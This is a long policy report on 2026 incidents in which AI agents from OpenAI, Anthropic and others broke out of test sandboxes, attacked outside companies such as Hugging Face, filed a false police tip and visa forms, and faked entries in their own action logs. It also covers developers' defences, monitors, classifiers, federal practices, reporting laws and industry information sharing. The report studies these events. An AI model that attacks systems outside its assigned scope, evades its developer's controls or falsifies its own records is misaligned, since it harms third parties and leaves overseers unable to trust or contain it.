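| OpenAI | A long guide with a checklist | Early results from replaying the Hugging Face attack | The customer's security team |
| Anthropic | Principles, with detailed settings in product manuals | Browser attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before new defences and 11.2% after | The user, who approves actions |
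| Google | Principles and a layered design | Attack tests on Gemini, in separate research | Whoever builds the agent, with a named human controller |
| Meta | Three yes-or-no questions | None needed for the rule, which is a fixed limit | The agent's designer |
| Microsoft | Named techniques and products | Marking outside text cut attack success from over 50% to under 2% in a 2024 experiment | Microsoft and the customer, in shares that depend on the service |

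The percentages come from different attacks on different systems, so readers can't use them to rank the firms. They also mostly measure prompt injection. A customer who wants to know how often an agent will exceed its instructions without being attacked has much less information.

The advice differs partly because the firms sell different things. OpenAI's guide suits a large company with a security department, while Claude Code's manuals suit a programmer at a keyboard. Microsoft already sells businesses tools for managing staff accounts, which extend naturally to accounts for agents. Meta had no comparable business platform for agents in 2025, which may be why its rule is short and mentions no product.

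### What a firm gains by giving advice

A chief information security officer can block a purchase, so a guide that addresses their concerns helps sell agents. The advice can also lead customers to a particular product. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI recommends the "auto-review" mode of Codex, its coding agent. In this mode, a second model examines any action that needs extra permission before the first model can carry it out, then either asks the user for confirmation or blocks the action. This may well be good advice, but it also advertises Codex in a report on OpenAI's own failure.

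A firm can gain more if rivals adopt its design. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Connecting each of 10 applications to each of 20 tools takes 200 separate connectors (10 × 20) without a common format, but only 30 with one, because each application and each tool needs a single connector. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all announced support for the protocol in 2025. That December, Anthropic handed it to a fund that it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block at the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects.

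The protocol doesn't lock customers in to Anthropic, since a connector written for Claude can also work with ChatGPT. But Anthropic benefits because tool makers have a reason to support Claude even if most of their users prefer a larger rival, and because its engineers helped decide how agents connect to other systems. Google had a similar opportunity with Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents that it released in April 2025, and it gave that to the Linux Foundation too. Customers would have had good reason to avoid either protocol if one competitor could change it at will.

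The protocol also makes it easier to break the Rule of Two by accident. A user might connect a mailbox one day, a web reader the next and a messaging service after that, and end up with an agent that has all three properties even though no single step looked risky. The protocol's specification states that applications should obtain the user's consent before running a tool, but also that the protocol itself cannot enforce this, so the makers of each application have to do it.

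Published advice can shift responsibility for an agent's failures from the developer to its customers. Anthropic tells users in the Claude Code manuals that they are responsible for reviewing commands before approving them. OpenAI's guide leaves it to security teams to keep agents within bounds. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the developer can point to advice that the customer ignored.

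Developers can reasonably leave some of the work of making agents safe to customers. Only the customer knows which of its files an invoice-processing agent needs, and it can easily withhold the rest. But the customer can't retrain the model or find out why Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project far more often than other models in the same situation. A fair division would give each side the risks it can reduce most easily, so the developer would remain responsible for how often the model misbehaves. The customer would also need to know that rate to decide how much access to give the agent, so the shortage of figures is a serious gap in the advice. Bystanders such as Hugging Face could not have used such advice, because they did not configure OpenAI's agents.

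Firms have reasons to keep guidance general. Advising customers to use short-lived credentials gives attackers nothing new, but publishing exactly what triggers a monitor would help attackers evade it. Rivals could also copy an unusually good monitor. Publishing a failure rate invites comparison with a competitor that has published none.

Precise promises can also be used against a firm later. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 November that its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If a future shutdown takes ten minutes, critics can cite the 35-second claim. EconoTimes reported the same day that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments, and was seeking a court order requiring safeguards. OpenAI's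 statement could help its defence by showing that it has acted, but it also gives California a list of controls to check. Such scrutiny gives a firm reason to publish more about its safeguards and to word each promise carefully.

### Did the advice follow the incidents?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes to their own systems clearly followed the summer's incidents. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that OpenAI was announcing stronger safeguards a week before its technical report of 26 August. According to the technical report, OpenAI was restricting outbound connections across its research systems to approved destinations and barring high-risk runs from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service. Untrusted code now has to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates it from the real one, behind two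 independent network barriers. OpenAI was also isolating or replacing shared services like the package server, and building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

Anthropic's main addition was a classifier, a program that sorts an agent's actions into permitted and suspect ones. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to more isolated environments. It had begun a wider effort in April, three months before the incidents became known, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and pausing most new product features. As part of that effort, its computing clusters began blocking outbound traffic by default. Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, especially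 those run by outside firms.

The advice to block unapproved traffic and limit access is among the oldest in computer security, and the developers were catching up with what they and others already told customers to do. OpenAI describes a similar gap in its monitoring, since its production systems had safeguards that the July evaluations lacked. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. With the production version of Codex and its standing instructions, the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level. If these results hold up, ordinary customers were better protected than OpenAI's own research network. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, gave no figure for "most", and changed the software and the instructions together, so their separate effects are unknown.

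That would explain why OpenAI saw little need to change its advice to customers. Its business guide is dated only August 2026, so the date doesn't show whether OpenAI finished it before or after the technical report. The guide's opening point about credentials fits the attack well, because the agents entered Hugging Face with other people's working credentials, but it is also standard advice that OpenAI could have given in any year.

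Anthropic explicitly distinguished testers from customers when it set strict practices for outside testers in August. The test environment may connect only to the model, and the access keys must stay outside that environment. Before a run, testers should have the model try to find a way out, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. These practices "do not apply to customers using safeguarded models", although Anthropic said it was preparing similar ones for partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

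The exemption exists because publicly released models have classifiers that block hacking, and because cyber tests are unusually likely to provoke it. This is reasonable for break-ins, but less so for the cases that Anthropic found in September, after it had written the practices. There is no obvious reason why a classifier that looks for malware would stop an agent from sending a false tip to the police or filling in a visa form. Anthropic advises testers to write limits as instructions. Doing the same would cost customers nothing and might prevent such mistakes.

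Customers could also learn from OpenAI's experience with impossible tasks. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the July evaluation had 989 tasks, including 198 that none of the models had solved before the attack. Those 198 were a fifth of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent that can report failure and stop has less reason to look for a way around its limits. A business could make this possible by telling its agent whom to contact when a file is missing or a page doesn't load, and by accepting an honest report of failure.

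OpenAI's September pause, which lasted until 1 October, began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In its November account, OpenAI conceded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. It now has teams of its models try to break through the barriers, and a run pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet.

### The ten federal practices as a yardstick

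The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October provide common points for comparing the two firms' August plans. As quoted in the National Law Review, the agencies advise developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The table below combines the Review's summary with details from The Vanguard USA.

| Practice | What the agencies advise | OpenAI, 26 August | Anthropic, 31 August |
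|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Least privilege, single-use machines, a strict list of addresses behind a monitored gateway | Approved destinations, virtual machines, two network barriers | Stronger isolation for the riskiest cyber tests |
| 2. Readiness | Severity scores, drills, outside auditors, and leaders who accept the risk before a run | Severity triggers and clearer decision rights, in development | Commitments sought from outside testers; METR review planned |
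| 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its software, the host computer and the network; set tripwires | Reasoning monitors, host sensors, tripwires | Live classifier and wider transcript review |
| 4. Secure monitors | Attack the monitors in tests and keep agents away from them | Automated probes that test the controls | Training classifier designed not to reward evasion |
| 5. Evidence | Keep tamper-resistant logs, model weights and refused actions | No change listed | No change listed |
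| 6. Shutdown | Stop the run, pause similar agents, revoke credentials | Tools to halt runs by type | Classifier ends the task |
| 7. Checks before restart | Rebuild from clean copies and replay the incident against the new controls | Estimate that current monitors would have caught the attack | Manual review before some high-risk training resumes |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify them and share timelines and transcripts | Clearer responsibility for notices | No change listed |
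| 9. Government | Make required reports, then volunteer incidents and near misses | No change listed | No change listed |
| 10. The public | Share details early, where appropriate | No change listed | Further analysis promised |

Both firms wrote most about containment and monitoring and least about evidence and reporting. OpenAI partly filled that gap with its disclosure process in September. The close match in the first rows doesn't show that either firm was following the agencies, whose document came out about seven weeks later. The firms may have had some influence on the agencies, since members of a NIST consortium commented on the document and the agencies could read the summer's incident reports.

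The agencies are more cautious about using models to test the barriers than OpenAI is in its public description, and recommend it only where a stray agent could not harm critical systems. Anthropic's request for a second sandbox without internet access more clearly meets that condition than a general promise to have models attempt an escape.

Meta's rule and the federal practices also cover different dangers. Meta wrote its rule for prompt injection, while the agencies exclude actions caused by prompt injection from their definition of a control incident. A business that follows only Meta's rule could still have an agent that misbehaves without any prompt injection, and one that prepares only for control incidents could overlook an attack hidden in an email. Least privilege helps against both, so it is a good place to start.

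The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. That gives developers a reason to align their own guidance with the agencies' list and to avoid promising anything beyond it.

The practices focus on training and evaluation, so they are an awkward fit for ordinary businesses. TechRadar's contributor points out that the monitoring advice covers the model, its software, the host and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a customer's agent acts. He recommends giving every agent its own identity and a narrow, short-lived credential. He sells security to such businesses, but the gap is real. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May workshop raised a similar concern, that isolating one computer may not stop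 an agent that can act through several connected services.

NIST plans separate guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants wanted clear responsibilities across vendors and stronger contract terms on who must give notice of an incident. Both matter when an agent's access has to be cancelled. The agencies advise a developer to revoke the credentials under its own control, but a token that a customer or a victim issued may keep working after the developer has shut the model down, until the issuer learns of the incident and cancels it.

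## What must developers report by law, and has it changed what they report?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report some AI incidents to the authorities. Only the Californian and EU duties applied in 2026, and neither clearly covered the attack on Hugging Face. California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. OpenAI did report it to the EU, although it may not have had to.

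### The four laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

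Only the state's attorney general can sue over a missed report, and only if the developer had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the act.

New York's RAISE Act shares SB 53's main definitions but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and contain the same four items as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In December 2025, before the final amendments, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) described the 72 hours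 as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If that remains the rule, a developer that spends three weeks deciding whether an event qualifies will still have 72 hours after that to report it.

Illinois' SB 315 also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if someone's life is at imminent risk. Fischer and Presta write that the act takes effect at the start of 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the duties begin on 1 January 2028. The later date seems more reliable because the law firm ties it to specific duties, including incident reports. Both dates could be right if the act takes effect a year before its duties begin.

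Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

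| Law | Duty applies from | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly reports by the new office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably January 2028 | Attorney general and emergency management agency | 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk | Not established |
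| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025 | AI Office | Without undue delay | No public report required |

All these reports go to public authorities. SB 53 does not require developers to notify the organisation whose systems an agent entered, so even if it had covered the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI might not have emailed Services Australia any sooner. California does require companies that suffer a data breach to disclose it, as KQED notes in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A company that an agent breaks into may therefore have to disclose the breach publicly even if the company that ran the agent says nothing.

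### Did the attack on Hugging Face meet California's definition?

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
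- A developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury.

The Hugging Face attack could not qualify as a theft of weights or a loss of control, because nobody was hurt. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and both kinds of conduct are covered by the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. But the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold, and a fall in a company's share value doesn't count towards the total. An autonomous attack that did $900 million of damage would not qualify either if it hurt nobody.

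Legislators chose to make the reporting requirement this narrow. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

The remaining category, deception, does not require any harm to have occurred. It applies when a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

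Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied these conditions to the attack in July and found all of them uncertain, noting that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's August review largely answered that question by finding successfully faked entries in the agents' records of their own actions, so the case for deception is now much stronger.

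The law's exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exception fits the text better.

Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that autonomous hacking makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in a model's abilities, and an intrusion that injured nobody and cost little is far less serious than mass casualties. But the clause requires only a demonstration of increased risk. Some 700 agents cooperated to get around their developer's controls and attack an outside company, which is fairly direct evidence of two of the dangers that the act names. A reasonable official could decide either way, which is awkward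 because developers must first apply the rule to themselves, in private.

State officials decided that the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August. He also said that what the state knew about the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases came from voluntary public disclosure, not from a reporting obligation, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The hearing's background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It leaves out deception, which suggests how people in Sacramento were reading the act. If harm is the only test, OpenAI plainly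 had nothing to report.

METR's findings came out two weeks later, but there is no sign that the state reconsidered. In a statement that Mission Local published on 9 September, a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said that legislators had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at AI companies. Mission Local added that the act had not covered the other summer incidents either, including the hijacked German wiki.

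If the deception clause did apply, the deadline would be 15 days after OpenAI discovered the incident. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, the deadline would be 4 August. Counting from 27 June, when on-call staff found agents using the message board, it would be 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

SB 53 also does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models, however much harm those models do. It only encourages them to. Kyla Guru, who works on Anthropic's safeguards, told the hearing that one model in the company's break-ins was not a frontier model.

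Governor Gavin Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires a yearly review, but only of which models and developers count as "frontier" or "large". The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to pass another law to widen that definition.

### What counts as a serious incident in the EU?

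The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta say this definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face is useful to developers but hard to compare with critical infrastructure such as a power grid, and the cost of cleaning up its servers is probably not serious harm to property.

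If EU law requires the incident to be reported, the most likely ground is a breach of fundamental rights, which include the protection of personal data. OpenAI's John Lindsay told the California hearing that the company had found no evidence of "broad" access to Hugging Face's customer data. That wording does not rule out narrower access, and the AI Office would need to know whose data any such access involved.

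The wider reading relies on the European Commission's guidelines, which count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. An intrusion into a company's production servers is such a breach. But the guidelines aren't binding, so a court could still hold that the act requires one of the listed harms.

OpenAI had a good reason to report the attack even if it preferred the narrow reading. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, that is up to $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. With a penalty that large, a firm that is unsure whether a rule applies risks much more by staying silent than by reporting.

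The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and had opened an inquiry by the middle of October. It had published no finding by the end of November. The inquiry suggests that the office prefers the wider reading, since it would have less reason to object to an incomplete report if OpenAI hadn't been required to file one. The office would probably have to defend that reading in court if it fined OpenAI, but the reading might never be tested if the office only asked for more information.

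The public would not necessarily learn more from a fuller report to the AI Office. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with one another.

### What the US government has demanded

Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no US federal law clearly required companies to report such breakouts. Bills in Congress, including one from Senators Hawley and Murphy, had not changed that.

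The White House has made demands of developers without a statute. In October, after Anthropic reported the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose their models' incidents immediately and to repair any harm quickly, according to Hoefer. A few days later it assigned Emil Michael to set up the federal reporting process.

"Immediately" is stricter than any of the four laws, but vague. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications the day before it published its report, but months after its model had submitted them. Whether that was immediate depends on whether the time is counted from the event, its discovery or the end of an investigation. The demand also had no stated penalty, but firms may still comply to stay on good terms with the White House, particularly if they want federal contracts.

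State law could eventually make a voluntary federal process of this kind binding on developers that opt in, without any action by Congress. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal rule or guidance document in place of the state's reporting requirement, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose this option and then failed to meet the federal standard would violate California law. Davis Polk describes a similar power in New York.

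The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The commission can demand internal documents and take action against companies that deceive consumers, but none of its rules requires a developer to report an agent's intrusion. Its inquiry gives developers a reason to correct misleading statements, but also to make fewer statements.

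### Why computer-crime law fits agents badly

The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access they had. Hamza Chaudhry, who works on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, told KQED that a foreign state would probably have violated the act if it had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did.

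When an agent hacks a company, it is hard to find a person who had the intent. One of OpenAI's agents reasoned that Hugging Face was not its assigned target and then attacked it anyway. In a human hacker, that would be strong evidence of a deliberate intrusion, but an agent isn't a legal person and can't be prosecuted. OpenAI's engineers are legal persons, but they meant the agents to attack practice targets, and there is no evidence that any of them wanted a real company hacked. The agent had the knowledge and people decided to run the test, so no single defendant had everything the crime requires.

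Carelessness is unlikely to make up for a lack of intent, because the act makes it a crime to cause damage recklessly only after intentional unauthorised access. A prosecutor might argue that OpenAI's staff accepted the consequences when they let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert. But that alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, and tolerating a risk is different from intending an intrusion.

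Each published incident weakens the defence. A developer that repeated Anthropic's tests today with the internet connection still open could hardly claim that it had not foreseen a break-in, and Anthropic's report would help prove that it had. Foreseeing an intrusion is still not the same as intending it, unless the intrusion is practically certain. But if legislators responded by punishing recklessness, it would become much riskier for a developer to publish what its staff had noticed.

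Civil law is more flexible, because a victim can sue a developer for negligence without proving that anyone intended harm. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked OpenAI and Anthropic who should be liable when a model carries out an attack without a human directing it. Until courts or legislators answer that, developers can't estimate very well how much liability an honest report might expose them to.

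### Do mandates make it less costly to be candid?

A legal duty to report should help a candid firm if it also applies to the firm's rivals. Suppose two competitors have had equally serious incidents. A firm that publishes loses 5 through legal bills and bad press, plus 10 in sales to its rival if the rival stays silent. A firm that publishes alone therefore loses 15, but if the law requires both to publish, each loses 5, a third as much.

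But a firm that breaks the rule while its rival obeys it saves the 5 and gains the 10. If investigators catch half the firms that hide an incident, the penalty must exceed 30 to deter them. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone is therefore unlikely to change a large developer's decision, though the embarrassment of breaking a safety law might.

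It is also uncertain whether violations will be detected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so California has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The act does bar employers from retaliating against employees who manage the risk of critical incidents and take their concerns to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

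The public may not learn whether a developer broke the law, even after someone openly accuses it of doing so. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this, and the state would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The example may also overstate lost sales, since business customers did not leave immediately when OpenAI and Anthropic admitted to break-ins. The risk of investigation is better documented. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that disclose information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI has since faced inquiries from Congress, the EU and California's attorney general. It also had the most serious known incident, so its candour explains only part of that attention. A broad reporting duty would at least let investigators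 start with reports from every developer, not just those that volunteered them.

Such a duty might have led Google to disclose one incident sooner. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. If they are right, Google probably knew by July, around the time OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing their first accounts, but no rule clearly required Google to do the same.

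The deadlines in the new laws would have affected firms differently. The table below compares those deadlines with the time each developer took to speak publicly, assuming the laws had covered each event. The comparison is rough because a confidential filing takes less time to prepare than a public statement.

| Case | Days from recognition to publication | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
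| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | 6 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic: police tip | 11 | Yes | No |
| OpenAI: message board found on 27 June | 39 | No | No |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | At least 43 | No | No |

Everything Anthropic published in these cases would have met California's 15-day deadline. The deadline would have forced OpenAI to report sooner in its two slowest cases, where earlier notice might have done the most good. For these events, widening the definition of a reportable incident matters more than shortening the deadline from 15 days to three.

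SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, so a developer can file one without alerting customers or rivals. This makes reporting less commercially damaging. But it also means customers can't reward a careful developer, and a firm that publishes its own incidents still does so while its competitors' filings stay hidden. If SB 53 had covered Google's incident, Google could have told the state in July and still left the public to learn of it from the *Wall Street Journal* in September. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, but it would not show whose agents caused the incidents.

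The confidentiality of incident reports is limited. The act lets the Office of Emergency Services share them with other state agencies and the federal government, and it contains no safe harbour (a rule that shields a firm from some penalties for what it reports in good faith). A developer that files a report may therefore be supplying evidence to another regulator.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If an incident falls outside the law's definition, a firm could in principle violate this ban by describing it badly, but not by saying nothing. This gives firms some incentive to stay silent about such incidents, though the good-faith exception keeps that incentive small.

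New York's law may create similar incentives. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the law encourages some actors to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file. Berman and Oberfield noted that a developer may qualify its liability by distinguishing what it controlled from what others did. That makes filing safer for the developer, but in a case like Anthropic's, where a contractor ran the test environment, it could also produce a report mostly about the contractor.

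In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It had opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Hugging Face attack may have changed its leaders' minds. But OpenAI had also already faced the consequences of disclosure, and a wider duty would expose its competitors to the same consequences.

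### Which disclosures did the law produce?

New York's and Illinois' laws required no disclosure in 2026 because their duties had not yet begun. SB 53 was in force, but Snow's testimony shows that it was not why OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave their accounts that summer. Google and Meta confirmed their incidents after journalists asked. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police and the State Department about its form submissions before the White House demanded immediate disclosure.

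OpenAI's report to the AI Office is the disclosure most likely to have been made because the law required it. It added little to what the public knew, because it went to a regulator and Hugging Face and OpenAI had probably both told the public about the attack by then. Securities law required Anthropic's share prospectus, which was public, but the four break-ins it covered were ones the company had already disclosed.

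SB 53 is more likely to have influenced the documents that accompany new models. Since January, large developers have had to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments before or at release, which they can do in a system card. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any such assessments for models they use internally. OpenAI and Anthropic already published system cards before 2026, so the act probably had more effect on when they publish them than on whether they do.

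None of these documents has to describe a particular intrusion in detail. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful to California than anything it would receive under SB 53. A developer could meet the act's reporting requirement with four short answers, while OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long.

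## Can rivals share what they learn from failures without publishing everything?

When a firm reports a failure, the lesson helps every firm, but the embarrassment and legal exposure fall on the one that reported it. Anthropic, Google and Meta could read OpenAI's 37 pages for free and check their own systems for the same weaknesses, while OpenAI faced the inquiries.

Suppose again that a firm that publishes alone loses 5 through legal bills and bad press, and another 10 in sales to its competitors. Suppose also that the lesson is worth 2 to each of five rivals. The rivals gain 20 in total (10 from the lesson and 10 in sales), so the industry as a whole is 5 better off, but the publishing firm is 15 worse off. If all six firms published equally often, the lost sales would roughly cancel out, and each firm would lose 5 per round and gain 10 from the others' lessons. But each would do better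 still by reading the others' reports and withholding its own.

Sharing failures in confidence might greatly reduce a firm's cost of honest reporting, to 1 for staff time. But confidentiality also makes it harder to notice when a member withholds a failure.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main confidential channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. It covers three categories:

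- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts by outsiders to steal or tamper with a model.
- Capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking, weapons development and acting autonomously.

Members may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as improving their monitors, evaluations or incident plans. A member therefore can't use a rival's failure in a sales pitch. But if executives learn how capable a rival's unreleased model is, it is harder to stop them from considering that when they plan their own releases.

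The categories cover some of the 2026 failures better than others. A developer could report under the third category that its agents look for unknown software flaws when they get stuck. But the mistake in Irregular's test environments was an open internet connection, which is neither a flaw in a model nor an attack on one. The first category might cover it if read broadly. A warning about the connection would have been useful to Meta, which hired the same contractor as Anthropic.

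Little is publicly known about how members have used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum writes that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no examples or count of exchanges. The events of the summer don't suggest that the channel worked quickly. A private warning after OpenAI's 27 June finding might have started Anthropic's search three weeks earlier. However, OpenAI says its leaders hadn't yet recognised the danger, in which case they couldn't have warned rivals about it.

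Competition law also restricts what rivals may tell one another. In the US and the EU, competitors may not agree to restrict competition, and authorities are particularly suspicious of exchanges about prices or future plans. Warning rivals to block internet access from package servers carries little legal risk. Telling them that a firm is postponing its October model because it keeps leaving its sandbox is riskier, since this reveals when they will face a competing product. An agreement among all six developers to hold back their models until someone found a fix would be riskier still, however much it helped safety.

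The Forum says it built legal and technical arrangements to comply with antitrust law, but does not describe them. One precedent is the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchanged information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. Congress wrote it with outside attackers in mind, so it is doubtful how far a similar exemption would cover a developer's account of its own agent's failures.

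### What METR saw and what it could publish

Developers can also show their evidence to an outsider who publishes only part of it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a single report on all four after the companies had approved which non-public details it could disclose. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against serious efforts to stop it.

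The companies had no right to veto the public report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. In exchange, METR let them redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves and leave the pilot unannounced, so a fifth company could have joined and withdrawn without readers knowing. METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

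These concessions probably helped persuade developers to take part, including Google and Meta, which publish little about their agents' failures. But a report that avoids comparisons can't help customers choose the more careful developer, so it does little to reward developers for being careful.

Anonymity also gives companies little protection in such a small group. A reader who knows that an incident happened at one of four companies has a 25% chance of guessing which one, and technical details improve the odds.

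A reviewer who relies on company information can also miss what the company has missed. Claude's January break-in happened weeks before METR's assessment began on 16 February, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

The review of the Hugging Face attack had different terms because the company involved was already publicly known. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI first invited the three reviewers for two days at the end of July. After pointing out gaps in the data, they returned for two more visits in August, six days in all. OpenAI responded with a fuller set of transcripts, which is good evidence that it wanted the review to succeed.

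OpenAI chose the dates the review would cover, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were out of scope, which helps explain why the review did not establish what OpenAI's staff knew in June.

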